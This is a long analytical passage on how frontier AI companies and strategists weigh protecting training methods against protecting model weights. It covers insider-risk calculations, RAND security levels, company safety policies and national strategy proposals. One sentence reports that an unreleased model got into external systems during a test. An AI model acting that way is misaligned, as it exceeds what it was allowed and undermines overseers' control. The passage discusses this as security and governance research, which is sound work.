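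OpenAI's arrangements are better documented. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", in which employees may work only on projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared.

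The tents caused problems. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company later refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says the policy frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

The tents may also have had gaps. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters about the shared code and said the company had kept much of its research documentation on the commercial services GitHub and Slack. If that was still true while o1 was in development, some employees might have been able to read about projects they were not allowed to discuss. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain critical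 details of its models. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI has also restricted access to sensitive research, and in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

OpenAI has punished breaches too. In October 2026 it parted with three researchers, saying an internal investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Dismissals probably deter careless sharing. But these were safety researchers, and Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that the case raised questions about independent testing. Employees who fear for their jobs may keep quiet about a dangerous model. Protected channels for whistleblowers, which RAND's framework includes from ISL2 onwards, could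 reduce that risk.

### A 2025 forecast of tighter secrecy

In April 2025 Dean forecast how AI companies would tighten security. Dean's five "secrets security levels" use RAND's classes of attacker but define success by results instead of a list of measures. To pass a level, a company must have a 95% chance of losing no more than a kilobyte of its most useful recent insights to the matching class of attacker.

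An auditor can confirm that a company screens new staff, as ISL3 requires. Dean's test is closer to what a company wants to know, but it is harder to apply because the company may never discover a successful theft.

The test is also very demanding. If a single insider is enough to fail it, and p is 0.5%, only about ten people can have access. To give 100 people access, a company needs p to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

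Dean expected about 2,000 people at the leading American company to have privileged access through 2026. At the rates Dean assumed, 10 to 20 of them would be compromised. The company would cut the number with access to 200 in 2027, and to about 100 by the end of that year, as AI took over more of the research and the government intervened. It would reach the top security level only in 2028, after another three to six months of work that relied mostly on surveillance by superhuman AI.

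By December 2026, companies had done more than Dean's description of relaxed start-ups in 2025 suggests. OpenAI had expanded its controls, and it and Anthropic had hired dozens of counterintelligence staff. But Dean predicted only that by the end of 2026 companies would not have done enough to stop an insider or a criminal group from taking a kilobyte, and none of the reported changes shows that they have. No company has published how many people have access to its main insights, so outsiders can't check the figure of 2,000. The cuts and the 2028 date are still in the future.

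### What secrecy costs

The best evidence on how secrecy harms innovation comes from patents during the Second World War. The US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret and lifted the orders together when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that the affected companies moved their patenting away from the fields under secrecy, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made the inventions harder to sell and harder for other inventors to build on.

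Longer secrecy moderately reduced later citations. In an earlier version of the study, reported in ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), later patents cited secret applications from 1945 about 15% more often than those from 1940, which had stayed secret for up to five years longer.

It isn't clear how much of this would apply to an AI laboratory. Part of the loss Gross measured fell on outside inventors who could not build on the hidden work, and a company protecting a lead wants to hold its rivals back in this way. The lasting move away from affected fields is more worrying, because it suggests that secrecy changed what the inventing companies themselves worked on. But the government imposed wartime secrecy on companies that hoped to profit from patents, whereas AI companies choose secrecy and can use their own methods immediately.

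Gross also found that the orders appeared to keep sensitive technology out of public view. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) makes the stronger claim that they kept inventions from the enemy. Documents are harder to keep from spies than from the public, as the leaks from Los Alamos in the same years showed.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues against extreme secrecy at AI companies. He says compartments leave fewer people to notice and solve each problem, and requiring security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers the companies can't do without. Researchers who find the rules unbearable may also take what they know to a nearby competitor. Brundage concludes that the drawbacks of protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would outweigh the benefits, though some are worth protecting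 for a time.

Aschenbrenner replies in *Situational Awareness* that the United States would do better to research at 90% of full speed and keep its secrets than to research at full speed and have rivals instantly steal the results. These are extreme cases, since real leaks take time and real secrecy is imperfect. The argument also holds in a milder case if the rival depends on leaks. Suppose secrecy slows the leader by 10% but lengthens the leak delay from three months to six. The rival slows down too, because it is copying a slower leader. The gap in methods grows from three months of research at the old speed to 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 months.

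The slower company loses 1.2 months of progress each year to a competitor that makes its own discoveries and doesn't tighten its security. If the slower company began three months ahead in methods, its lead would be gone in two and a half years. With a 50% slowdown, an example Brundage uses, the lead would be gone in six months.

Aschenbrenner accepts this point and calls it a tragedy of the commons, because each company has a reason to stay fast and open even though the country would gain if they all accepted some delay. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same incentive in a post quoted by AsiaOne, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A common standard would remove much of a company's disadvantage against American rivals, but not against a foreign laboratory that makes its own discoveries. The case for a standard also depends on the slowdown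 being closer to 10% than to 50%, which nobody has measured at a frontier laboratory.

Aschenbrenner thinks companies would need government help to stop a determined state, but could do much better on their own against ordinary economic espionage. His example is trading firms such as Jane Street. People at these firms told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their advantage, yet the firms stay profitable. This is evidence that a company can protect ideas simple enough to explain in conversation. But trading firms often use long noncompetes, which California forbids, and they face less pressure from foreign intelligence services. Their secrets also sometimes leak. In 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and the rival firm Millennium over an options strategy that had reportedly earned Jane Street about $1 billion in 2023. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the parties settled.

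Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need to know the key implementation details of a breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. By the insider arithmetic, a group of 50 has a 22% chance of including at least one spy, compared with 99% for a group of 1,000. A company could therefore gain a lot by strictly protecting a few recent breakthroughs and letting all its staff see ordinary techniques. This would also answer much of Brundage's objection.

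### Does automated research reduce the number of people who know?

If AI agents run most experiments, a laboratory needs fewer people who understand each method. Agents also don't leak methods by taking jobs at rival companies or talking socially. Dean expected automation to be a large part of why a company could reduce its circle from 2,000 people to 100.

However, those 100 people might each know more than a researcher does now, because someone who supervises agents across the whole laboratory would see the results of hundreds of experiments, including the failures. At p = 0.5%, insiders would expose an average of 39% of the secrets at a company with 100 supervisors who see everything, compared with 63% at the earlier company of 1,000 researchers in five compartments. But the chance of losing everything would be 39% at the automated company, compared with 10% at the earlier one. In this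 example, automation reduces the average loss but makes a total loss more likely, unless the company also divides its supervisors into compartments.

Automation also moves knowledge into records. A human researcher may try an idea, see it fail and never write it down, whereas an AI agent usually leaves a log of its instructions, code and results, and often some of its reasoning. A spy who read those logs might learn both what a method is and why it works, and so gain some of the tacit knowledge that once required hiring a person.

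A company can protect logs in ways it can't protect memories: it can encrypt them, delete them, record who opens them and withdraw access the day somebody resigns. Bulk copying would also be easier to notice than memorization. But an employee could ask an AI assistant to reduce a gigabyte of logs to the ten most useful findings, then memorize the answer. Limits on large data transfers would not stop this, so the company would have to monitor questions to the assistant as well as outgoing traffic.

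AI can help with that monitoring. OpenAI has already asked its models to identify the recorder found in its conference room as part of a security investigation, according to Bonifacic (2026), *OpenAI Says It Found A 'Sophisticated Recording Device' Hidden In Its Offices*. Reading every employee's questions and messages would be far more intrusive, and some researchers would probably leave over it.

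If a company trains its research agents on its own experiments, the agents' weights may contain its methods. A thief who stole the weights would get the finished model and could ask it how the company trains its systems, gaining some of the knowledge needed to build the next one. Strong protection for weights would therefore protect some insights too, but the people who supervise the agents would still know the most important findings.

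## Why security effort went to model weights first

In late 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect one file, which contained the weights of the company's Claude model. No other asset at the company got more security resources. Clinton said Anthropic worried less about the file's commercial value than about dangerous people getting hold of the technology.

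Security researchers also started with weights. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. RAND acknowledged that architecture, training data and source code also needed protection, but left them out of the report's scope. It said it focused on weights because the risk was large and reducing it was feasible.

Sella Nevo, the report's first author, explained the choice in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Asked why his team had not begun with code or powerful algorithms, he agreed that those mattered but said the team had decided to "at least start" with weights. Two years later he co-wrote RAND's report on insights.

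### Testing the reasons

Nevo's first reason was that weights combine everything a company puts into a model: computing power, data and training methods. A thief who copies the file gets the benefit of all three without having to supply them. Rodriguez asked whether the file would lose its value as newer models appeared. Nevo said that mattered for competition between countries, but a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. His estimate may be right for a country with no advanced AI industry, but it looks too high for China, which trails the United States by roughly seven or eight months on most measures.

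Nevo was more worried about someone using a stolen model to cause terrible harm, such as by making a biological weapon. A company that runs its own model can monitor what customers ask and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can run the model in private and retrain it until it stops refusing. A model that can help kill millions of people is still dangerous a few months later, when its developer has a better one.

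How much a theft adds to this danger depends on what anyone can download legally. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late" to worry about leaks because open-source developers were catching up so quickly. If a free model reaches the same dangerous ability six months after the theft, defenders have still lost six months in which to fix software or prepare for an outbreak, and that could do great harm. Free models may also lag further in the most dangerous skills, as the British and American evaluators found when they tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks.

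RAND's second, practical reason was that a company can keep weights in a few known places and limit how much data leaves those places. From the second of RAND's five security levels for weights, the company stores them only on servers, never on laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who is 98% sure that each of 50 employees with full access won't leak the weights. There is still a nearly two-thirds chance that at least one of them will. The company can cut that risk by removing most people's access to the file, but it can't do the same with a training method that those 50 people need to understand.

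Weights can still be stolen even when a company knows where they are. Companies must run their models on machines that serve customers, often in data centres they rent. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of an older Anthropic policy, argued that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage teams had to include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nevo called machine-learning software shockingly insecure. He also described the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers believed to work for Russian intelligence got into more than 200 organizations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and went undetected for about 14 months.

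Even so, the practical argument for securing weights first has held up fairly well. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for protecting finished models against the most capable states, and RAND thinks companies could build it now with proven technology. Protecting insights to the same level might require researchers to live on site.

RAND's reason for leaving out training data is weaker now than it was in 2024. RAND observed then that companies often collected data from public sources or bought it from dealers, so they had less exclusive control over it. Companies now spend heavily on producing their own data, and Ho suspects that better data explains most recent progress in methods.

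Weights are also easier to audit than know-how, which makes them convenient to regulate. An inspector can check which machines hold the file and who has permission to read it, but not what 200 researchers remember. A 2023 White House order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government who possessed the weights and how they protected them. California's SB 53 also singles out unreleased weights. Being easier to check doesn't make weights more important, but a company that has to report only on its weights has a reason to spend its security budget on them.

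### What the companies have promised

Anthropic publishes detailed commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade of any company assessed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists dangerous capabilities and the protections developers should have in place when models reach them. Its provisions on theft concern model weights. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing biological weapons, or could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with level 4 of RAND's 2024 framework.

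The policy treats training methods as trade secrets. Anthropic may remove them from its public risk reports, and outside reviewers must keep proprietary details such as a model's architecture and size confidential. But the policy sets no level of protection for training methods. Anthropic (2026) takes a similar approach to legislation, proposing a definition of "critical safety incident" that begins with the theft or malicious modification of weights.

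Anthropic's other documents partly cover insights. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to restrict employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run), monitor access to valuable intellectual property and sweep its offices for listening devices. These plans were part of a security standard that, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), mainly aimed to stop people from obtaining weights illicitly. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insiders compromised by a state, from the threats the standard had to withstand. A company can partly make up for that gap in protecting weights by letting very few people read the file. The gap is more serious for insights, because they leak mainly through insiders.

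In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." This could include stealing training methods, but the roadmap also covers sabotage, so "model training" may refer mainly to tampering. By January 2027 the company also wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by insiders. That would help protect know-how, although the records would be valuable to a spy.

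OpenAI covers insights less directly. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, bases safeguards on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit American and European legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the security measures include encrypting weights and following ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. A company can apply ISO 27001 to its training methods, but the standard doesn't single them out.

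In a 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that giving outsiders access only through an interface kept "model weights, source code, and other sensitive information" under control. The statement covers insights written as code, but it doesn't address access by staff.

OpenAI also began rewriting its rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into external systems during a test, and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Those controls are a response to the model's behaviour, but they could also make it harder for an employee to copy research files.

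Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* originally had security levels from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that the company admitted to being at level 0. The September 2025 revision matched dangerous capabilities to levels of protection against weight theft, but set no separate level for training methods.

All three companies do protect their insights. Anthropic and OpenAI limit who knows about some projects, and Google DeepMind uses noncompetes and delays publication. But they mostly treat this as ordinary commercial secrecy and leave it out of their safety commitments.

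A reasonable argument for treating model weights and training methods differently is that the public has more reason to demand a commitment to protect the weights. If a terrorist uses a stolen model, strangers suffer most of the harm. A company that loses its methods suffers much of the harm itself, so it has a reason to guard them without promising the public anything. The argument fails if the company says it will use its lead to keep the public safe, because the public then has a stake in the methods too.

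### Aschenbrenner's argument about timing

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that insights needed the strongest protection years before weights did. He thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it, but that the methods labs were discovering in 2024 would go into much more powerful models later. He expected training text to run short, and thought researchers were already finding the solution in reinforcement learning and artificially generated data. If a company waited until its models were dangerous before tightening security, its rivals would already know how to build them.

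He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by about mid-2026.

Aschenbrenner was right that the next big advance would come from reinforcement learning, which the reasoning models released within months of his essays relied on. DeepSeek matched o1 well before his deadline, but this doesn't confirm that American secrets leaked. DeepSeek had published its own training procedure four months before Aschenbrenner's warning, and better security in San Francisco could not have undone that publication. His expectation that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets therefore looks too optimistic, at least for this advance.

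Weights have become much more valuable. In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Someone who stole such a model could use it to develop new methods, which was not true of GPT-4. The case for protecting insights first was strong in 2024, when new methods would stay useful longer than the weights of the time. By late 2026 that difference had mostly disappeared, and companies needed to protect both.

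Aschenbrenner also said that securing weights would take years of preparation, which was a good reason to start early. Anthropic's experience supports him. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolated networks would slow its work, and it planned to run some finished models in isolation soon.

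### Preventing misuse and preserving a lead

People who disagree about which asset to protect first often have different aims. Some mainly want to stop a thief from causing mass harm, while others want to keep a company or country ahead. The table shows how the consequences depend on who obtains which asset.

| Recipient | Gets model weights | Learns a training method |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist or criminal group | Can misuse the model immediately, with no direct effect on the lead | Gains little without the chips to train a model, though a cheap technique might improve a free one |
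| Rival laboratory | Closes the gap at once, then falls behind again unless the model speeds up its research | Can build better models from then on |

To prevent misuse, a company should protect weights first. A single theft is enough to cause a disaster, and the company can't get the file back. Most groups that want to cause mass harm could not train a frontier model even with perfect instructions.

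For preserving a lead, it matters how often each kind of loss happens. In the earlier example, steady leaks cut a 12-month lead by 3.7 months for as long as they continued, while a theft erased the whole lead but let it recover over the next 12 months. If thefts happen at random, r times a year on average, the average loss of lead from theft is:

loss in months = 12 × [1 − (1 − e^(−r)) / r]

This reaches 3.7 months when r is about 0.79, or one theft every 15 months. If thefts are less frequent than that, the leaks shorten the lead more on average than thefts do.

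Known thefts are much rarer than that. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two. The clearer case was Meta's Llama, which Nevo said the company had been giving to almost anyone who asked and planned to release anyway. Some thefts may have gone undetected, though. The calculation also leaves out the two worst cases: the theft of a model that can automate research and a theft during a pause for safety work.

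Anthropic's policy aims both to prevent misuse and to protect a technical lead. Under its recommendations for the industry, companies bound by a common safety regime would not have to guard their weights against each other. This makes sense for preventing misuse, because a careful rival is unlikely to help terrorists, but it doesn't protect a lead, because that rival can still catch up.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Leaked methods could shorten the delay by helping competitors catch up, even if nobody stole the weights.

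### The lack of a standard before 2026

Companies may also have left insights out of their commitments because they had no workable standard to follow. On July 20, 2026, 12 days after Anthropic's current policy took effect, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic roadmap for protecting insights. Anthropic refers to RAND's level 4 for weights, and anyone can look up what that level requires. For insights, the nearest equivalent was Dean's 2025 scale, which set limits on how much a company should lose without specifying the measures it should take.

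This can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before RAND had finished its standard for weights. In 2024 the company also planned controls on training techniques, even though there was no standard for insights, and it could have made those plans binding.

The earlier work on securing weights was still useful for protecting insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate protection for weights as a starting point, partly because a thief can learn some of a company's methods from the weights themselves. Most of the measures at their lowest security level come from the framework for weights.

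The framework also lets a company choose different levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. But each company decides which insights to protect, so a promise to meet level 2 would mean little unless an auditor could see which insights it covered. If the lack of a standard was the main obstacle to such promises, companies can be expected to start including them when they next revise their policies.

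## What published AI strategies do about knowledge people carry

Strategists disagree about whether anyone can stay ahead in advanced AI for long, and therefore about how much leaks matter. Some want a lead of a year or more and would restrict researchers' lives to protect it. Others expect methods to spread, and rely on control of chips, agreements between governments or the threat of sabotage. One group now wants AI companies to publish almost all their research.

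### A government project with restricted staff

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed some of the strictest protection for insights. He wanted the United States to be one to two years ahead when AI began to automate AI research. It could then spend perhaps six extra months making sure its most capable systems were safe, or use the time to stabilize the world after someone invented a new weapon.

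Aschenbrenner called for protecting weights in data centres with no outside network connection and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in rooms designed to keep out eavesdroppers, like those where officials read classified documents. They would need security clearances and would face integrity tests, constant monitoring, strict limits on who knows what, and much less freedom to leave. He thought only a government could do all this, partly because it can send leakers to prison and vet people more thoroughly than a company can.

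Aschenbrenner's historical example is a single measurement. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a nuclear reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got a similar measurement wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published result to check against, the German project chose heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner considers this a decisive mistake. Some historians doubt that it was decisive, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement, and the army apparently thought pure graphite would cost too much.

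Szilard also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because he acted while only a few people knew the result, not thousands.

His plan has no good fallback if insights leak anyway. He thought the United States might still win narrowly, but that a lead of only a month or two would leave it no time for safety work.

### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the idea of a government project that would merge the leading American companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A merger would end the race between Western companies, but it might make China race harder. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively opposed it, mainly because it would put great power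 in few hands. They did not set a target for the lead.

They found it unclear whether a single project would improve security. It would have fewer sites to protect and could expect more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target. The government could help several companies improve their security without merging them.

The insider arithmetic from earlier also applies to merging AI companies. Suppose five companies each have 100 people who know all their methods, and each person has a 0.5% chance of working for a foreign state. If every company has different methods, the state will learn 39% of them on average. If the companies merge and 200 people know everything, the state has a 63% chance of learning it all, so the average loss is higher. It would be lower only if fewer than 100 people knew everything.

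The result reverses if all five companies have discovered the same methods. Before the merger, the state needs one insider among 500 people and has a 92% chance of having one. After the merger, the chance falls to 63%. Frontier laboratories often match each other's advances within months, so the truth is probably between these cases.

### From *AI 2027* to publishing the research

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast, not a recommendation. In its scenario, the leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals and about six months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. China constantly poaches the company's algorithmic insights. Stealing the weights is a much bigger operation that may work only once, so Chinese leaders debate whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. China steals a later model in early 2027, and by that autumn its laboratory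 is only about two months behind.

In the more hopeful of the scenario's two endings, the American company slows down to make its AI safer, and the government gives it computing power taken from its domestic rivals. The company can slow down without falling behind mainly because it has more chips, since its foreign rival already has much of the company's know-how.

In July 2026, several of the same authors published a plan that does not depend on a technical lead. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) until 2040. The plan would allow dozens of companies to catch up with the frontier.

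The plan would still protect weights against the most capable states, but it would make nearly all other research public, including code, experiments and methods. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models. One layer of protection for the weights would be a limit of about 1 megabyte a second on outgoing data. At that speed, stealing 2 terabytes would take about 23 days.

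The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* explains why they gave up on secrecy for insights. They consider protection against the most capable states "incredibly difficult", because people can memorize so much algorithmic progress. They compare three arrangements that would allow research to continue, with rough guesses of how much of that progress would leak from each:

| Arrangement | What researchers may do | Share of progress that leaks |
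|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Publish nearly everything | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Work inside a secure site and go home | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Stay on site, with no outside communication | About 14% |

The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of large datasets, which would remain private. In the second arrangement, the authors expect people leaving the site to be the main route for leaks. A fourth option would ban large-scale AI research entirely, leaving no new methods to leak. The authors say they are not security experts.

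They prefer the first arrangement because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If research is public, independent scientists can check a company's safety claims, and a company can't secretly train its AI to favour its owners. Publication also removes much of the reason to race, since any competitor can immediately use a new method. They acknowledge that some companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them publicly.

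Their main defence against leaked methods is to develop fewer of them. If methods improved threefold a year for five years, and the leaked share were a share of the logarithm of that growth, a hidden project would become about 40 times as efficient under total transparency, 13 times under filtered transparency and twice under algorithmic security. If regulators held progress to 1.5-fold a year (an invented figure), the hidden project would become less than four times as efficient even under total transparency. In this example, that is a smaller gain than it would get from the faster research under filtered transparency, where staff can go home.

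The plan's authors would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training problems.

Hidden projects matter because Plan A depends on both governments knowing where the chips are. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the group's estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Better methods shorten that time. If the project obtained every new method and methods improved threefold a year, then in under four years its chips could do as much work as all of today's chips do now. At 1.5-fold a year, that would take just over ten years.

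In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's plan, one critic argued that penalizing researchers for sharing new knowledge would be the strongest brake on dangerous research, and that the plan gives it up. The critic feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar share for past progress, but that doesn't rule out a future discovery that needs much less computing power.

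The politics may be harder than the technology. Cotra (2026) argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that publishing their research would make AI companies much easier to govern. But the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China. Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR, expects a weaker system that relies on outside auditors. Those auditors also carry secrets. In METR's first test inside a company, one employee spent three weeks hiding from his manager how the work was going. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20% in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up.

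### Deterrence instead of a lasting lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that trying for a lasting lead is itself dangerous. They expect that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its data centres before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The aim is a stalemate in which no country dares to rush.

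Hendrycks and colleagues identify weights and research ideas as the core information in AI, and want companies to protect them from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Companies would limit access, run insider-threat programmes and close the blinds during internal presentations. Governments would change the law to permit deeper background checks, and would tell other AI companies about dismissed employees who posed a high security risk. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how officials in a rival country could pressure a visiting researcher to reveal confidential ideas before letting them leave.

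But they consider it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower. The effort could take years, and many researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. They write that at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Forcing these researchers out would send their talent and knowledge abroad.

Some leakage may help a strategy that relies on threats of sabotage, because countries have to see enough of each other's work to know when to make those threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for states to watch one another. This balance is difficult to strike for know-how, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to a breakthrough may also learn how to achieve it.

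Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors. An AI inspector could read a company's code and report only whether the company was following the rules. A human inspector might learn the company's methods by accident and would remember them after leaving.

If insights leaked to a rival state, the strategy could still work, because it doesn't depend on being ahead. If they leaked to terrorists, the main remaining protection would be control of chips, since inspectors can count and track chips but not ideas. But that protection weakens as methods improve, because a group then needs fewer chips to build something dangerous.

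### Leads that depend on chips

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain at least a temporary advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that cooperated. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that slowing authoritarian rivals by a few years could give democracies time to build AI more carefully. In both essays, he relies mainly on denying those rivals chips and chipmaking equipment.

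Secrecy is not a main part of either proposal, although Amodei knows that insights leak. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. He was sure people were trying to steal them and wanted more help from the government. Anthropic's policy covers the security of its weights.

A hardware advantage preserves part of a lead even if every insight leaks, but a lead of several years would require an enormous one. In the earlier leak model, suppose methods improve threefold a year and the rival's computing power grows fivefold. A two-year lead then requires 225 times the rival's effective compute, all of it from hardware if insights leak instantly. If insights take a year to leak, the leader needs 75 times the rival's hardware, still far more than most estimates of the American advantage. Export controls could reduce the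 hardware needed by slowing the rival's growth. If the rival's computing power only doubled each year, a two-year lead with instant leakage would require 36 times its hardware.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) aims for American dominance in AI, mainly through lighter regulation, more data centres and tighter export controls. It calls for government agencies to help companies protect their innovations from hackers and insiders, but gives little detail on how.

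In Plan C, a plan from 2026, a responsible company spends its own lead on safety. If its closest competitor has as many chips, the company can't rely on chips for that lead. At the same rates of progress, a one-month lead would then require a leak delay of two and a half months, and a 12-month lead would require about two and a half years. Plan C could therefore depend more on secrecy than Aschenbrenner's plan or Amodei's, even though it needs a shorter lead.

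### Restricting the research

A treaty that limits chips gets weaker as methods improve, so MIRI proposes restricting the research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would stop countries from training more capable general AI models. It would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or that could help someone evade the treaty's inspections. MIRI wants these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, so that researchers could still build safe AI for particular tasks. It cites the limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents.

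This treaty does not depend on any country being ahead. If it works, there would be few new insights to leak, but researchers would still know what they knew when it took effect. According to the draft, inspections meant to catch secret violations would not prevent a country from breaking the agreement openly. That country's researchers could then resume work with the methods they remembered. The restrictions might have to last many years, because the conditions for lifting them could include a long record of success in making AI safe.

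Barnett and Scher of MIRI listed about 400 open questions about governing AI. They suspect that security for algorithmic secrets is more neglected than security for model weights, and they ask what protecting those secrets would cost and whether existing law could help. One possible precedent is the American "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain nuclear information as classified from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen.

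Several of their questions concern people directly. They ask whether employees of advanced AI projects should have to report foreign travel, whether immigration law could encourage experts to stay in countries that join an agreement, and whether governments could use funding or social norms to discourage research into more efficient methods. They also ask what anyone can do to limit the spread of algorithmic secrets once released, but they don't propose an answer.

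### Accepting that methods spread

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta should let anyone download its models. He thought China would get American models even if they were closed, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are poor at stopping it. In his view, closed models would mainly shut out small companies, universities and allies. He hoped the United States could keep a first-mover advantage by building the best open ecosystem, but he did not propose separate protection for training methods.

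Hendrycks and colleagues reject the unrestricted version of this approach because nobody can withdraw weights after releasing them. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon would remain available forever. Meta has also become more cautious, and Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it would need to be careful about what it released. By then Meta was spending heavily to recruit researchers from rivals that kept their methods secret, so open models evidently did not give it everything it needed.

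In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) also expects know-how to spread, and argues that governments shouldn't weaken safety rules to win a lead that will disappear within months. Abiri doesn't conclude that companies should release everything. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Abiri thinks one reason is that researchers take their expertise with them when they change jobs, and that neither confidentiality agreements nor trade-secret law prevents this.

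CAISI still put the lead at about eight months for April 2026, and Abiri's figures don't show that it has vanished. Eight months is less than Aschenbrenner or Amodei wanted, but it could be enough for a plan that needs only a few months. The evidence for rapid spread is therefore a stronger objection to plans that need a longer lead.

### How the strategies compare

| Strategy | Lead needed | Weights | Insights and people | If insights leak |
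|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 1–2 years, mainly for safety | Isolated, guarded data centres | Vetting, compartments and limits on leaving | Little room for safety work |
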